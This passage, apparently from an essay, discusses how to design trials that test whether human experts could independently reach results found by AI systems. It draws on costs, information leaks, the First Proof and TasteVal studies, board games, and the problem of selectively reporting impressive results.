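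Showing that the chance is below a stricter limit, such as 0.01 per expert-year, would take about 300 expert-years of work without a success. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compares AI models with human researchers, valued experts' time at $119 an hour. At that price, the trial with 30 teams would cost about $1.7 million, and 300 expert-years would cost about $74 million. Hardly anyone could therefore afford to show that an idea was out of reach, although experiments can show fairly cheaply that an idea was within reach.

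These limits also assume the teams are independent. If all 30 teams learned from the same textbooks that a certain approach never works, their failures are weaker evidence than 30 independent failures would be.

### Pay, tools and leaks

Experts may not try very hard to solve a problem if they suspect that an AI has already solved it, since someone else will get the credit. An hourly wage won't make them more enthusiastic, so the organisers could add a prize and promise that a successful team may publish before the company releases the AI's result.

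The rules on computers determine which reading the trial tests. Letting experts write their own search programs tests the assigned-expert reading, while limiting them to pen and paper tests the unaided one. Whether to allow AI is harder to decide. A team that solves the problem with a language model may have contributed little more than a hint like the one GPT-5.5 needed for the unit distance conjecture. But researchers who use AI every day may do worse than usual without it, so a trial that forbids it could underestimate them. One group could use ordinary software and another a specified model, and the organisers could first check whether that model solves the problem alone.

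Asking an AI for help can also leak the problem. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) tried the unpublished problems in *First Proof* on AI systems. They switched off the setting that lets companies train on users' conversations, but Google still kept the data for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second round, they allowed contributors to discuss their problems only with AI services that kept no data. This ruled out trying the problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro beforehand, because it was not available on those terms. A trial with human experts would need similar rules for everyone who sees the problem or the hints.

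Experts who check the result can't take part in the trial either. Daniel Litt, for example, would have been a good participant for the unit distance problem, but he had checked the proof. A company that wants a trial should reserve some specialists for it before asking others to check the proof. If Lean can verify the proof, fewer people need to read it.

The result may not stay secret for long, because a rival's model may find it too, as happened within a day with VP ≠ VNP. After publication, there is almost no time to run a trial. Porto reports that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had computer-checked versions in two proof systems within hours, and that families of counterexamples in higher dimensions were circulating within days. By then it would have been difficult to find an interested algebraist who hadn't seen the answer.

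### Unpublished human answers

Nobody appears to have run a sealed-result or graded-hint trial of an AI's idea with human experts. First Proof has developed most of the methods needed for one, but it does the reverse, giving AI systems problems that mathematicians have already solved.

In the first round, in February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and their colleagues published ten questions with encrypted answers, then released the answers about a week later. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system, and the organisers did not grade the results. For the second round, Abouzaid and colleagues had each contributor write a statement beforehand about the argument's novelty, general strategy and difficulty, for instance how long it had taken to find. The organisers ran the AI systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, such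 as Ocelot and Badger, before sending the solutions to referees. Afterwards they published the problems, both sets of solutions, the referees' reports and the systems' logs.

The third round used human proofs of up to 12 pages. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil, an academic team's program that uses models from several companies, had solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven for $36, and every problem was solved by at least one system.

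Like the co-scientist's success with Penadés's problem, these results don't show whether people can reach an AI's ideas. But the test could be reversed, with an AI company contributing ten unpublished results for mathematicians to attempt. The encryption, anonymous refereeing and published records could stay much the same, and the statements of strategy could become the hints. The time limit would have to be longer, since 24 hours is very short for a person.

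Such a test is also easier to repeat with an AI than with a person, because a mathematician who has read the answers can no longer take it. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes running an AI system on the third-round problems after their answers had become public. The researchers left the contributors' statements out of the input and kept the system offline, so it had no access to the intended answers.

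### Experts and an AI on the same tasks

TasteVal gave experts and AI models the same problems under the same conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks in machine learning, such as choosing the best training data for a language model, and kept them secret so that nobody could look up a solution. They recruited 24 experts, with at least two on each task. The expert or the model decided which experiments to run, and the same AI coding agent ran them without being told whether it was working for an expert or a model. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on one AI chip and 120 hours in total.

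Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert for 4 to 16 hours of reading before the task, when the experts knew only its general subject. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

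Both sides could make progress on the problems in this race, so the result doesn't show that the experts couldn't have had the model's ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had another AI model search the literature for the methods in 540 final submissions from 18 models, and it found no submission with a newly invented component. The experts didn't invent any either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified one. Opus 5.5 seems to have won by choosing better among known methods, which is a gain in *p*, the chance of success per unit of effort.

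TasteVal also has too few experts to show that experts could not have found an idea. It averages three per task, and even if all three missed a model's idea, an expert's chance of finding it could still be as high as 63% (the 95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3</sup>).

Participants also got a score after almost every experiment, unlike people working on a problem like the unit distance conjecture. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell by about half. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it fits the earlier point that a search is much harder when you can't tell whether you're getting closer.

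### Before and after strong programs

Board games offer a kind of natural experiment, because players left detailed records from before and after strong programs arrived. The earlier games show what experts did before they had seen a program's answer. But nobody had asked those players to look for something better, so the record tests the actual-effort reading, meaning whether experts would have found the idea with the effort they were already making. The later games show how quickly players adopt an idea, as Go players did with the early 3-3 invasion, but not whether they would have found it without the program.

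A proper trial would show professionals a position in which a program ranks an unusual move first, and record whether they choose that move after an hour, after a day, and after a hint such as "look at the left side". The players must not have studied similar positions with a program, and few professionals are likely to qualify now.

### Keeping records from the start

An easier approach is to record what researchers are thinking before the AI answers. In *A Human–AI Theorem Connecting Spontaneous and Field-Induced Mechanisms of Collective Behavior*, the physicist Yin (2026) asks whether an AI can produce a hypothesis outside its human collaborator's "active hypothesis space", roughly the ideas the person is considering at the time. Yin and an AI studied chains of spins, which behave like tiny magnets. They proved that a chain in which each spin interacts with its two nearest neighbours on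 each side is equivalent to a simpler chain with only nearest-neighbour interactions and an outside field. A 1990 paper had argued that no one could derive this equivalence spin by spin in three dimensions, because the result of two rotations depends on their order. The AI avoided this problem by using reflections.

Yin's account draws on a timestamped transcript of the conversations, which can show who wrote an idea down first. By Yin's account, for example, the last generalisation, to chains whose interactions vary from place to place, was his own rather than the AI's. But a transcript can't show what he might have thought of the following week, and an idea that one physicist isn't considering may be familiar to another. A list of every approach the researchers were considering, written before each session, would be more informative. Other experts could write similar lists without seeing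 the AI's reply.

Organisers also need records of the problems the AI failed to solve. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's 372 results of October 2026 came from about 4,000 problems, and that only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Without the full list of problems, nobody can tell whether the ones the AI failed to solve were also the ones people find hardest. If an organiser picked the most impressive of the 372 results for a sealed trial, the outcome would not apply to the rest.

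*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this kind of selection by testing language models on a random sample from a collection of conjectures proposed by human mathematicians. A trial with experts could sample an AI's results in the same way. Suppose a company sealed 40 results and the organisers drew ten at random. Having three teams attempt each one would take the same total effort as having 30 teams attempt a single problem. The organisers would learn little about any one result, but if teams solved four of the ten, that would be direct evidence that assigned experts could have reached a fair share of the AI's results.
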